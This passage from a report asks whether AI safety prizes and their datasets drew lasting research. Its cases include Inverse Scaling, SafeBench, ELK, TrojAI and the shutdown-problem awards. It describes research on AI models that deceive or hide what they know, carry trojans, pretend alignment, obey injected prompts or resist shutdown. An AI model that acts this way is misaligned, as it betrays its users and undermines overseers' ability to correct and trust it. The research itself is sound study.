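Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation, though they didn't test it: a task may contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. One contest question asks which a beagle is not: a type of dog or a type of pigeon. A small model can't interpret the question and answers at random, so it is right about half the time. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't process the "not", so it picks "dog" with high confidence. A larger model may process the "not" and answer correctly.

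The table shows the trend on PaLM for each task and the results McKenzie and colleagues report for GPT-4, which OpenAI released after the contest.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size increases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, whatever the outcome | Falls, then rises | Near perfect |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Falls, then rises | No result |
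| Modus Tollens | Judge a simple logical argument | Falls, then rises | Near perfect |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a different ending | Falls, then rises | Worse than chance |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Falls, then rises | No result |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Falls, then rises | No result |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Rises | Near perfect |
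| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that would help answer a question | Falls | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Falls | Mixed |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Falls | No result |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying commands in it | Falls | No result |

McKenzie and colleagues note that the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks with a U-shaped trend: Modus Tollens, Memo Trap, NeQA and Resisting Correction. Wei and colleagues agree that these tasks were not solved. On NeQA, for instance, even the best model was close to guessing. The organisers were also unsure whether GPT-4 belonged in the same series as earlier GPT models, so its high scores might have some cause other than size.

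The trends could also change without a larger model. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in front of each question, accuracy on the four remaining tasks no longer fell steadily as models grew, but became U-shaped on three and flat on Redefine. When the solved example also included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size got almost every Modus Tollens question right. But in the organisers' own tests, adding examples made every model they tried worse on Sig Figs.

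By the end, the organisers could no longer claim that models would generally keep getting worse at these tasks as they grew. Seven of the eleven trends had turned upwards or disappeared on PaLM, and GPT-4 did well on one of the other four. Researchers could discover this only by running the same tasks on new models, so the datasets were still useful after the claim they were meant to support had largely failed.

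In the first version of their paper, Wei and colleagues tested only the four first-round winners, using modified prompts, and reported that three of the four trends reversed. Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers, objected that some of the changes made the tasks easier, for example by showing the model a solved question. With the original prompts, only two of the four reversed. If the organisers had published only a description of their tasks instead of the exact materials, it would have been much harder to tell whether the model or the prompt had caused the difference.

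This paper, however, is weak evidence of follow-on work by the definition used here. Najoung Kim, one of its two lead authors, also co-wrote the organisers' paper, and work on the first version began before the contest had finished. The paper made excellent use of the data, but we can't tell from it whether outsiders stayed interested.

### Later uses of the Inverse Scaling tasks

Three years after the contest, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) studied a new form of the contest's question. It tested whether reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, do worse when they think for longer. It found very little of this effect on the tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize.

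They therefore built new tasks. In one, the model reads about two objects, such as an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant mathematics, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right when it reasoned briefly, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. With five distracting passages in the question, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning grew longer.

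This work clearly extends the contest's question, but we can't count it as follow-on work because Perez is again an author. It also counts somewhat against the theory that shared data keep people studying a question, since the researchers mainly carried over the idea that more computation can make a model worse. The old datasets were useful for showing where the new effect was absent, but the researchers had to make their own data to study it further.

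Clearer evidence of outside use comes from a November 2026 paper, four years after entries closed. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) tested a way to make language models follow the text in the prompt instead of repeating memorised facts. Their method compares the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for altered versions, then favours the words that depend most on the altered parts. None of the three took part in the organisers' paper.

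One paper used Memo Trap, which asks a model to end a well-known quotation with a different word, to test whether its method also helped when an instruction conflicted with a memorised phrase, and it did. Memo Trap was a supporting test, as the main experiments used other datasets. Using it meant the researchers didn't have to write hundreds of altered quotations themselves.

Lee and colleagues also scored the task differently. The contest compared the probabilities that a model gave to two possible endings. McKenzie and colleagues had admitted that a model might choose the usual word under this method but still go on to write something new. Lee and colleagues let the model finish and checked whether its answer ended with the requested word. Anyone who reuses an old dataset can make this sort of improvement, but the new scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

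One paper uses the inverse scaling contest's data to answer a question other than whether larger models do worse. This shows that the data remained useful, but not that outsiders kept working on inverse scaling. A count of papers that use the datasets would not separate work on inverse scaling from work on other questions. That would be a serious flaw for a funder who wanted to know how models fail as they grow, but it might not matter to one who just wanted to provide useful tests.

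Researchers who reuse data from the Inverse Scaling Prize may use quite different questions for what they think is the same task. The prize's Hugging Face page lists only the four first-round datasets, last updated on 8 October 2022. Its version of Redefine has 900 examples, while the final one has 1,244. Resisting Correction appears there under an earlier name with 300 examples, while the final version has 7,344. The complete set is on the project's website under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

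The growth of the field is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out in this case. Research on language models has expanded so quickly since 2022 that we'd expect someone to use almost any suitable public test.

We would learn more by comparing the eleven tasks with each other, because they came from the same organisers and won the same size of prize. Neither factor could explain why outsiders used one task often and another hardly at all, but differences in quality might. Memo Trap is quick to explain and applies to any model that might repeat something it has memorised, but few researchers would want a logic test whose answer is always "yes".

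### Eight benchmarks from SafeBench

SafeBench awarded prizes for safety benchmarks. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, funded the $250,000 prize pool, which was half the maximum advertised by an earlier contest of the same name. Judges assessed whether each benchmark measured safety clearly, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easily people could evaluate the results. The rules also required benchmarks to separate safety from general ability, so that nobody could improve a safety score just by building a more capable model.

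The Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* announced the winners in April 2025. The top three received $50,000 each and the others $20,000.

| Benchmark | Prize | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | 40 professional-level cybersecurity exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | 97 tasks and more than 600 security tests for AI agents that handle untrusted data |
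| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Experiments on trojans in language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | 40 critical weaknesses in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images for testing models' safeguards |
| Poser | $20,000 | 324 pairs of models, one of each pair only pretending to be well behaved |
| SAD | $20,000 | More than 13,000 questions about what a model knows of itself and its situation |
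| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Laboratory instructions with errors for the model to find and correct |

These benchmarks vary more than the eleven Inverse Scaling datasets, which all had to follow one format, so a user can try two of them, Memo Trap and NeQA, with almost the same program. Using Poser requires examining the internals of hundreds of models, and using CVE-Bench requires setting up web applications in an isolated environment. Sharing the material removes only part of the work, and the remaining work differs greatly between benchmarks.

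Teams might have built all of these benchmarks even without the prize. The Center for AI Safety excluded benchmarks released before the contest opened in March 2024, but a team that had published one after that date could submit the existing paper. Some teams may have started because of the contest, while others may have already been building a benchmark and entered when they heard about the money. To tell them apart, we'd need to know when each team began and what it would have done without the contest.

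By the time Cybench won, the American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate leading models, according to the newsletter. The award therefore can't have caused that use. At most, the contest could have encouraged the team to build the benchmark or publicised it during judging.

Governments and AI companies were also worried that models might help people break into computer systems, and Cybench's 40 exercises gave them a convenient way to check. Outside funding is therefore the most plausible of the rival explanations for Cybench. The institutes and Anthropic had money for testing models and would probably have spent some of it on cybersecurity even without this benchmark.

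The newsletter doesn't name any users of the other seven benchmarks, but they may have had some, since it describes each winner only briefly and researchers may use a benchmark without telling its makers. Early use by three large organisations also doesn't show that Cybench will last, because testers will want harder exercises if models learn to solve all 40.

The eight winners can be compared in a way that idea contests and benchmarks don't allow, because they all released public material, answered the same call and won on the same day. Three received the same larger prize, and the other five received the same smaller one. If a shared artifact were enough to keep research going, outsiders should be using all eight, at least to some extent.

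A fair count would have to leave out the builders' own papers, cover equal periods, and separate evaluations by AI companies from studies that improve the benchmark or use it to answer a new question. A company may run the same test on every model it releases, which produces a long record of use but perhaps very little research.

We expect the results to be as uneven as they were for the software engineering datasets that Kotti and colleagues studied. If they are, publishing a benchmark is not enough, even when judges have picked it from nearly a hundred. The most likely reasons for the difference would then be how much work each benchmark takes to run and whether anyone already needs the answer it gives.

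## Records of essay and idea contests

Between 2017 and 2023, four idea contests offered money for work on AI safety, and none gave entrants a dataset or a scoring program. The figures in the table come from the organisers, except the entry counts for the AI Alignment Prize, which come from *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.

| | AI Alignment Prize | Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize | AI Worldviews Contest | AI Alignment Awards |
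|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2017 to January 2019 | January to February 2022 | Launched March 2023 | Winners announced July 2023 |
| Money awarded | $60,000 | $274,000 | $225,000 | About $66,000 |
| Entries | 99 over four rounds | 197 | 135 | 118 |
| Prizes | 17 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | 6 | 7, plus honourable mentions |
| What became public | Articles that entrants posted online | Summaries of about 90% of the entries, with objections | Six winning essays | Winning entries, with judges' comments |

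### Why the AI Alignment Prize stopped

The AI Alignment Prize, funded by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, rewarded articles on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. The organisers had planned to give away $5,000 in the first round but tripled the sum after receiving more than 40 entries (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018, *Announcement*), though interest fell afterwards.

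| Round | Entries | Winners | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev announced the last winners, they wrote that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form. One of the organisers later added that it wasn't fun to work on a project that didn't grow.

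As the last column of the table shows, the average entry was worth more than five times as much in the fourth round as in the first, yet the number of entrants had fallen by three quarters. A reader argued at the time that the number of entries should level off, because each dropout improves the odds for the rest. The organiser replied that nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000, and that people cared more about prestige, which shrinks when fewer people enter, so each small round makes the next one smaller. In terms of the entry condition, the credit fell faster than the expected prize rose. Entrants also couldn't know how few rivals they had until the round was over.

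Readers and organisers had other explanations. The first rounds may have benefited from novelty. Perhaps 30 people tried once, saw how polished the winning entries were, and gave up. Others may have felt they were competing with funded professionals. One reader went through the awards and couldn't find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner, who won in the last two rounds, replied that he had been studying molecule design and finishing coursework when he wrote his earlier entry. A survey of people who entered only once would have helped decide between these explanations.

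### Whether the prize caused the winners' work

Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), won the first round with a post classifying the ways a measure can fail once someone optimises for it. He commented under the announcement by Mowshowitz and colleagues that the post had sat in his drafts for months, about a fifth finished, and that he probably wouldn't have completed it without the prize. He also said the prize got him to start writing in public. Within months, he and a co-author turned the post into a formal paper.

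Vanessa Kosoy, who tries to prove mathematical guarantees about how learning agents behave, said something similar. She thought that without the prize she would probably not have written the essay that set out her learning-theoretic agenda, or would have written it much later, because she was usually reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. But she had already won twice for work in the same area, so the prize seems to have changed what she published and when, more than what she studied. After the contest ended, she offered about four hours a week to mentor people, especially newcomers who wanted to contribute to the agenda.

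The prize probably did not prompt some of the other winning work. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the top award to a 67-page paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. A reader objected that the paper had already been under way. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that he wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money, and that he thought a rule against rewarding work already under way would push every winner to pretend that the prize had made the difference. Rewarding such work is a sensible way to run a prize, but it makes the winners a poor sample for measuring the prize's effect.

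*Embedded Agency*, a sequence of posts by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, won $7,500 in the last round. It is about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and so can't model that world completely from outside. Garrabrant had worked at MIRI since at least the first round, and we doubt that a prize of this size had much effect on a long project by someone whose job was research. Its later influence is also hard to measure, because researchers can easily mention a way of framing a problem without citing its source, which is the kind of hidden citation that Meng and colleagues measured.

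Turner's prize entry on attainable utility preservation left a clearer trail. The idea is to stop an agent from causing damage that its designers forgot to forbid. The designers give the agent several extra goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × average change in what the agent could achieve on the extra goals

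The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room. Driving through a vase would change its prospects on three extra goals by 6, 3 and 0 points, an average of 3, and driving around it would change nothing. If λ is 1, the robot ends up with 7 points if it breaks the vase and 10 if it avoids it, although nobody told it that vases matter.

More than seven years after the last payout, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extended Turner's method by letting the designer choose any scoring function in place of his measure of what an agent could achieve. It also replaced the fixed λ with one that adjusts as the system runs, which gives a formal guarantee about how often the system will break its limits. In November 2026, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) also cited Turner's method, but only as related work. According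 to that paper, Turner's method protects the agent's own options, whereas the paper's approach is meant to protect the person the agent looks after.

So an idea from an essay contest can be extended years later even if the contest produced no dataset. The prize contributed little. Turner had already developed an earlier approach to the same problem for a job application and a statistics project, working five to ten hours a week, and he said the core of that approach came to him within an hour of thinking about a published list of safety problems. Other groups had been publishing on side effects since 2016. Turner and others also later tested his idea in SafeLife, a benchmark for side effects, so it didn't survive entirely without a shared test.

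### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which in early 2022 offered far more money for work on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer.

ARC's standard example is an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture. To detect this, people train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internal state. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A "direct translator" gives the answer contained in the AI's internal state, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the camera would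 believe. Their answers differ only when the camera shows a false picture.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asked entrants to propose a way of training the reporter that should produce a direct translator. ARC then tried to describe a possible world in which the method would produce a human simulator instead. A proposal that survived all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far earned at least $5,000. The maximum was $50,000, for an idea ARC hadn't considered that looked promising or took a new insight to break.

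By 14 January, 25 people had sent 30 proposals to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and ARC gave eight people a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Most entries arrived in the following month. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. No prize exceeded $20,000.

Sam Marks won that amount in the first round. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes his proposal to require the reporter to be continuous. For example, a thief might put up a screen in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. On the ninth attempt the camera records the screen going up, but on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. Almost nothing in the room differs between the two attempts, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers. But a human simulator switches from "the diamond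 is gone" to "the diamond is safe". Designers could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers change sharply when the AI's internal state barely changes.

ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely alters a sentence but reverses its meaning, so for this AI the honest reporter would be the one whose answers change abruptly.

Most of the 197 proposals covered ground that ARC had already explored, and ARC admitted that it had underestimated how much they would converge. ARC also wanted people to understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* describes the contest as mostly a way to find researchers whom ARC might hire. A count of papers about the contest would miss any such hires.

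ARC published its objections alongside the main families of proposals, leaving a record of failed approaches somewhat like Yann LeCun's handwriting leaderboard. These counterexamples also served as a rough test, since each new proposal had to answer all of them. But only ARC could decide whether a proposal had passed, and it didn't plan to keep judging after 15 February.

### Datasets that came after the ELK contest

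About a year and a half later, other groups began to build test material for ELK. ELK is therefore the closest thing in AI safety to an experiment in adding a shared artifact to an idea contest after it has ended.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, August 2023) introduced four public datasets. One adapts ARC's diamond example into short Python programs. In each program, a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault, and then three measurements check for the diamond by its shine, hardness and name. In some programs, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock and other code makes the vault show the right shine and name, so all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

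The training data include 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fakes of this kind. A method has to separate real diamonds from fakes without seeing the correct answers for the untrusted programs. The best techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did worse than a model that had the correct answers. The contest had some direct influence on this work, because Nate Thomas, one of the five authors, had shared an ELK prize with Beth Barnes.

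In December 2023, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues released 12 datasets and 96 models trained to make systematic mistakes, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the question but give a plausible wrong answer when "Bob" appears, for example by accepting a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, on easy questions with "Alice". The main test is whether the probe still identifies the correct answer on hard questions with "Bob".

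They scored probes by how often a true statement received a higher score than a false one, where guessing gives 0.5. They then measured how much of the gap between a bad and a good reference score the probe closed:

share recovered = (probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

On the hard Bob questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe recovered 75% of that gap, for a score just under 0.79. A detector trained only on trusted examples distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95.

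The common test also let researchers compare rival methods, which an essay contest could hardly have done. In 2022, Collin Burns and others published a way to find truth inside models with almost no labelled data. On the hard Bob questions, this method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the examples, which is closer to its intended use.

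### What later ELK research used

Some later work did use the quirky models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) found that detectors usually did very well on arithmetic, had mixed success elsewhere, and did worse on the more capable of the two models it compared. It continues the original project so closely that we wouldn't treat it as independent evidence of interest. *MechELK* (2026) also evaluates a method on the quirky data, though it describes the dataset differently than the dataset's makers do. It reports finding hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

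Other researchers made their own test models. In May 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, then tried to recover the word (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*). In October they followed this with *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, which studied three families of models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One, for example, writes as if it knows the user is a woman but says it doesn't know. They found that writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue worked best. They released the models and code as a public benchmark. One co-author, Samuel Marks, appears to be the Sam Marks who won $20,000 from ARC.

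Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets for this kind of research are too easy. In those datasets, truth is often the most prominent pattern, the true and false examples are balanced, and the model is capable of answering every question. They built datasets without each of these features, and no method did reliably well on any of them. Fabien Roger, who had led the work on measurement tampering, is a co-author. Like the study of longer reasoning that grew out of the Inverse Scaling Prize, this research used new datasets to study an existing question.

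Papers have also continued to discuss the idea without using the datasets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) presents its classifiers as a promising approach to ELK. *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trains a second persona to reveal what the model knows, cites both ARC's report and the quirky models as earlier work.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses ARC's direct translator and human simulator to explain the problem. Its method trains a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, labelled by quality, with the aim that the model will then behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This is very close to a group of 2022 contest entries that proposed training on increasingly careful human judgements and extrapolating to the truth. ARC objected that the model may behave badly when the labels go beyond any evaluator who could have produced the training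 data. Four years later, researchers were able to test much the same proposal on real models because language models had become good enough, whether or not anyone had read the contest entries.

### Whether the datasets made the difference

ARC's contest ended in February 2022, and test datasets appeared in August and December 2023. Burns and others published their method before either dataset existed, so experiments on the question had already started without them. The series of experimental papers that followed the datasets therefore does not by itself show that the datasets succeeded.

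The timing also makes it hard to tell whether the dataset led to more research. The quirky models are altered versions of Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral, which all came out in 2023. Researchers could then download capable models and look inside them, so we would expect more experiments on hidden knowledge after 2023 even if nobody had published a dataset for it. A better test would take the share of each year's language model papers that are about ELK, before and after August 2023, and compare it with the same share for a question that had no dataset.

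Our best guess is that the datasets helped turn ELK into an experimental topic, more by demonstrating a method than by being used directly. Anyone can adapt the method of training a model to hide something and then trying to get it out, and several groups did so with their own models.

The datasets also changed the question researchers were working on. ARC wanted a training method that works in the worst case, meaning that nobody can think of a situation in which it fails. A probe that recovers 75% of a gap is useful, but it clearly fails that standard. After the contest, ARC kept to the theoretical version. It published a paper on formalising a problem it called central to its approach to ELK, though an organiser's own paper doesn't count as follow-on work. A funder who cared about the worst case could reasonably conclude that all the experiments since 2023 had made little progress on it.

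### The AI Worldviews Contest

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran the AI Worldviews Contest to seek challenges to its own views. Before the contest, the panelists' estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if such AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to about 50%.

Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists six winning essays, which shared $225,000 in two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. He warns that the judges didn't accept every argument in the essays and sometimes rewarded a crisp case for a conclusion they disagreed with.

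Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, objected that readers couldn't tell which arguments had impressed the judges and which they had rejected. He wrote under Open Philanthropy's announcement that entrants and judges had put in a lot of effort and that "almost no one will know what to do with all of that". Another reader had asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft answered that its staff held a range of opinions, and that he wouldn't interpret the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton", even for the judges.

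We don't think this makes the contest a failure. A funder that pays for the best objections to its beliefs and finds them unconvincing has learned something, and it may avoid an expensive mistake if one of them is convincing. But outsiders learned very little from Schukraft's answer. Several winning essays argued that the risk was low, which led some outsiders to draw the wrong lesson. One reader was upset that Open Philanthropy seemed to be growing less worried about AI.

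The essays provoked some argument. One of the two first-prize essays, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, argued that low interest rates show investors don't expect AI to transform the economy within 30 years, so either investors are wrong or such AI isn't close. Mowshowitz had already published a rebuttal, and he regretted not entering it in the contest. Another critic questioned the link with interest rates, arguing that if news of powerful AI made people eager to invest, they would supply more funds for lending, which could push rates down.

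Mowshowitz also set up prediction markets on which essays would be worth reviewing. Based on the markets, he read and responded to Quintin Pope's essay, in which Pope argues that human evolution doesn't give us reason to expect a sudden leap in AI abilities. Mowshowitz didn't expect to get to the other four essays. Michael Cohen, who won a third prize, later rewrote his essay with Marcus Hutter.

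Open Philanthropy could have answered Mowshowitz with little effort by having each judge publish their probabilities from before and after reading each winning essay, with a sentence on the argument that changed them. Readers would have known where to start, and later essayists could have tried to shift the same probabilities. This small dataset would also have shown whether the contest met its aim, which a count of follow-on papers does not.

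### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on two questions that researchers had already posed. The first came from a 2021 paper on goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an AI system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The second, from a 2015 paper, was the shutdown problem of how to build a capable agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to get itself switched off. Open Philanthropy supported the shutdown contest with a $75,000 grant.

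The seven main prizes totaled $61,000. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that a shutdown-friendly agent cannot meet two reasonable requirements at once. First, if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected value. Second, if one action is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer it, whatever the chance of shutdown. The example below uses invented numbers to show the contradiction.

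| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 2 | 20 | 3.8 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 19 | 17.2 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown, so the agent must prefer A to B. By the same rule, it must prefer C to D. But B beats C in both columns of outcomes, and D beats A in the same way, so the agent must also prefer B to C and D to A. These four preferences form a cycle, so the agent can never settle on a choice.

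Nate Soares, a judge who co-wrote the 2015 paper, expected this result to be a useful tool, since anyone with a new proposal can now be asked which requirement it gives up. The result has one of the advantages of a benchmark, because anyone can check the proof and apply it to a new design after the contest ends, which isn't true of an essay about interest rates.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000. He proved more general theorems about why the problem is hard and proposed agents that lack a preference between some options. Someone who can't choose between two careers may still be unable to choose after one of them offers an extra $100 a year. Thornley wants an agent to lack a preference between being shut down sooner and later, even if one option becomes slightly better, so that it has no reason to interfere with the button. His entry contained no data, but he and several colleagues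 later trained simple agents with a reward scheme based on the idea. He also published the theorems in a philosophy journal.

One prize went to work that had produced shared datasets. Ethan Perez, an organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize, and three colleagues had used language models to write 154 datasets for testing other models. They found that larger models are more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. AI Alignment Awards divided the $6,000 among the three colleagues because Perez had advised the contest. The datasets existed before the award, so the contest deserves little credit for any later use of them.

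The same people often appear in several of these contests. Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000 here for work on goal misgeneralisation, had also won an ELK prize. Ryan Carey won $2,500 in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize for work on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Four and a half years later, he announced a conference paper on the same subject in a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (Akash, 2023). The paper argues that corrigibility isn't quite what safety requires and proposes a different condition, which includes obeying an instruction to shut down.

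Research on the shutdown problem has therefore continued since 2015 with no central shared dataset, which is evidence that work on a question can last without one. But Carey and Thornley are specialists who might well have worked on it anyway, and a few committed theorists can continue studying a topic for years without attracting many others. Once people had models to test, ELK drew a wider range of experimenters, including groups with no apparent link to the contest.

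## Submission records of standing leaderboards

Standing leaderboards usually list a date and team name for each entry, which makes it easier to see who worked on the question, and when, than after an essay contest. The four leaderboards in the table all test something that matters for AI safety and opened between 2018 and 2020.

| | Task | Opened | Money | Latest dated activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
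| TrojAI | Detect trojans in trained models | 2020 | Government contracts for chosen teams | Dataset from December 2024 |
| RobustBench | Classify pictures correctly despite small hostile changes | 2020 | No prize | Models from 2024 |
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge | Never be confidently wrong about a picture | 2018 | Prize promised, amount undecided | Entry from December 2019 |
| SafeLife | Reach a goal with few side effects | 2020 | No prize mentioned | Launch in 2020 |

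None of these leaderboards provides the ideal test, which would be a contest that kept its leaderboard open for years after paying its last prize. But they differ in who paid, who scored entries and how much work it took to enter, and these differences help explain why people used some more than others.

### TrojAI's rounds

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 because it was worried that organisations might buy or download models that someone had tampered with. It paid research teams to write detectors, programs that examine a trained model and estimate how likely it is to contain a trojan. In 2022 it extended the programme and added a second task, removing a trojan without making the model much less accurate.

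*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes a series of rounds meant to get harder. For each round, NIST released some trained models and kept others hidden. Teams sent in their detectors, NIST ran them on the hidden models, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. Outsiders could register if they named a contact at an institution.

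Each dataset has a date in its name, so we can count them by year.

| Year | Datasets | Models | Kind of model that first appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 4,176 | Image classifiers |
| 2021 | 5 | 7,055 | Language models for narrow tasks, such as judging sentiment |
| 2022 | 4 | 2,562 | Object detectors and cybersecurity models |
| 2023 | 5 | 2,734 | Agents trained by reinforcement learning |
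| 2024 | 10 | 2,737 | Large language models |

The rounds contain 19,264 models in total, and roughly half have trojans. The organisers produced twice as many datasets in 2024 as in any earlier year, but far fewer models than in 2021. Large language models take much more computing to train and test, and one of the 2024 datasets has only 23 models. The programme also trained 28,235 models that it left out of the rounds. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* also releases these models, with a warning that they may be poorly trained.

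This gave anyone studying trojans more material than most university groups could have produced themselves. But the table measures only what the organisers supplied, which can keep growing while the number of users falls.

### Who entered TrojAI

The first round finished in the summer of 2020. To pass, NIST required a detector to have a cross-entropy loss below 0.3465. Lower is better, and the measure penalizes confident wrong answers most. The threshold was half the loss of a detector that gave every model a 50% chance of containing a trojan, which would score about 0.693.

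*TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020), a message to participants, reports that four teams had passing scores on the test models. NIST then ran the four teams' detectors on another hidden set. IceTorch (0.22) and Perspecta (0.28) met the target there, while trojaicy (about 0.40) and Cassandra-XF (about 0.41) missed it. Perspecta was one of the teams with a contract. The message includes no funding information for the other three, so some may have been outsiders.

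Two years later, Majurski (2022) announced the tenth round in *Round10 is Live on the Leaderboard* and asked teams that hadn't submitted for a while to consider submitting again. This suggests that some teams had stopped taking part, though an organiser might include such a request in any announcement.

Counting the teams listed in each round would overstate how many were still active, because a team could appear in a round without doing any new work for it. When the third round opened, Taylor Kulp-McDowall, who worked on the programme for IARPA, told participants that NIST had automatically run every detector still in its shared folder on the new models.

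At least four teams were still competing in 2024, and by July four had perfect scores on the first dataset of large language models. Their detectors had rated every model with a trojan as more suspicious than every clean one. But the test set had only 12 models, so a perfect score was much easier to get than in the early rounds, whose test sets had 100 or more. IARPA also had four contracted teams at the end of the programme, led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton. If these were the same four, the leaderboard's top places in 2024 are not evidence of interest from outside the programme.

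The leaderboard's archive lists submissions by team. Comparing the team names with IARPA's contracts, and excluding automatic reruns, could show how many teams without contracts entered each year and when they stopped submitting.

### Outside use of TrojAI's data

Reese and colleagues admit that they "had hoped to engage with the research community more than was achieved", though they add that researchers around the world used the datasets to develop new methods. They don't say how many researchers they engaged or how many used the datasets, but we take the admission seriously because managers usually present a programme in the best light in its final report.

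Reese, who managed the programme, was more upbeat in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, saying that TrojAI's data seemed to have become a standard for research on this kind of attack. He gave the example of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, which had no part in the programme but used the data to develop a sort of firewall for reinforcement learning agents. This is use by outsiders, the second of our three grades, but we can't tell how common such use was from one example given by the programme's own manager.

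He also counted more than 150 publications by the contracted teams and the evaluators. We don't count these as follow-on work because IARPA paid for them, just as we don't count an organiser's own papers.

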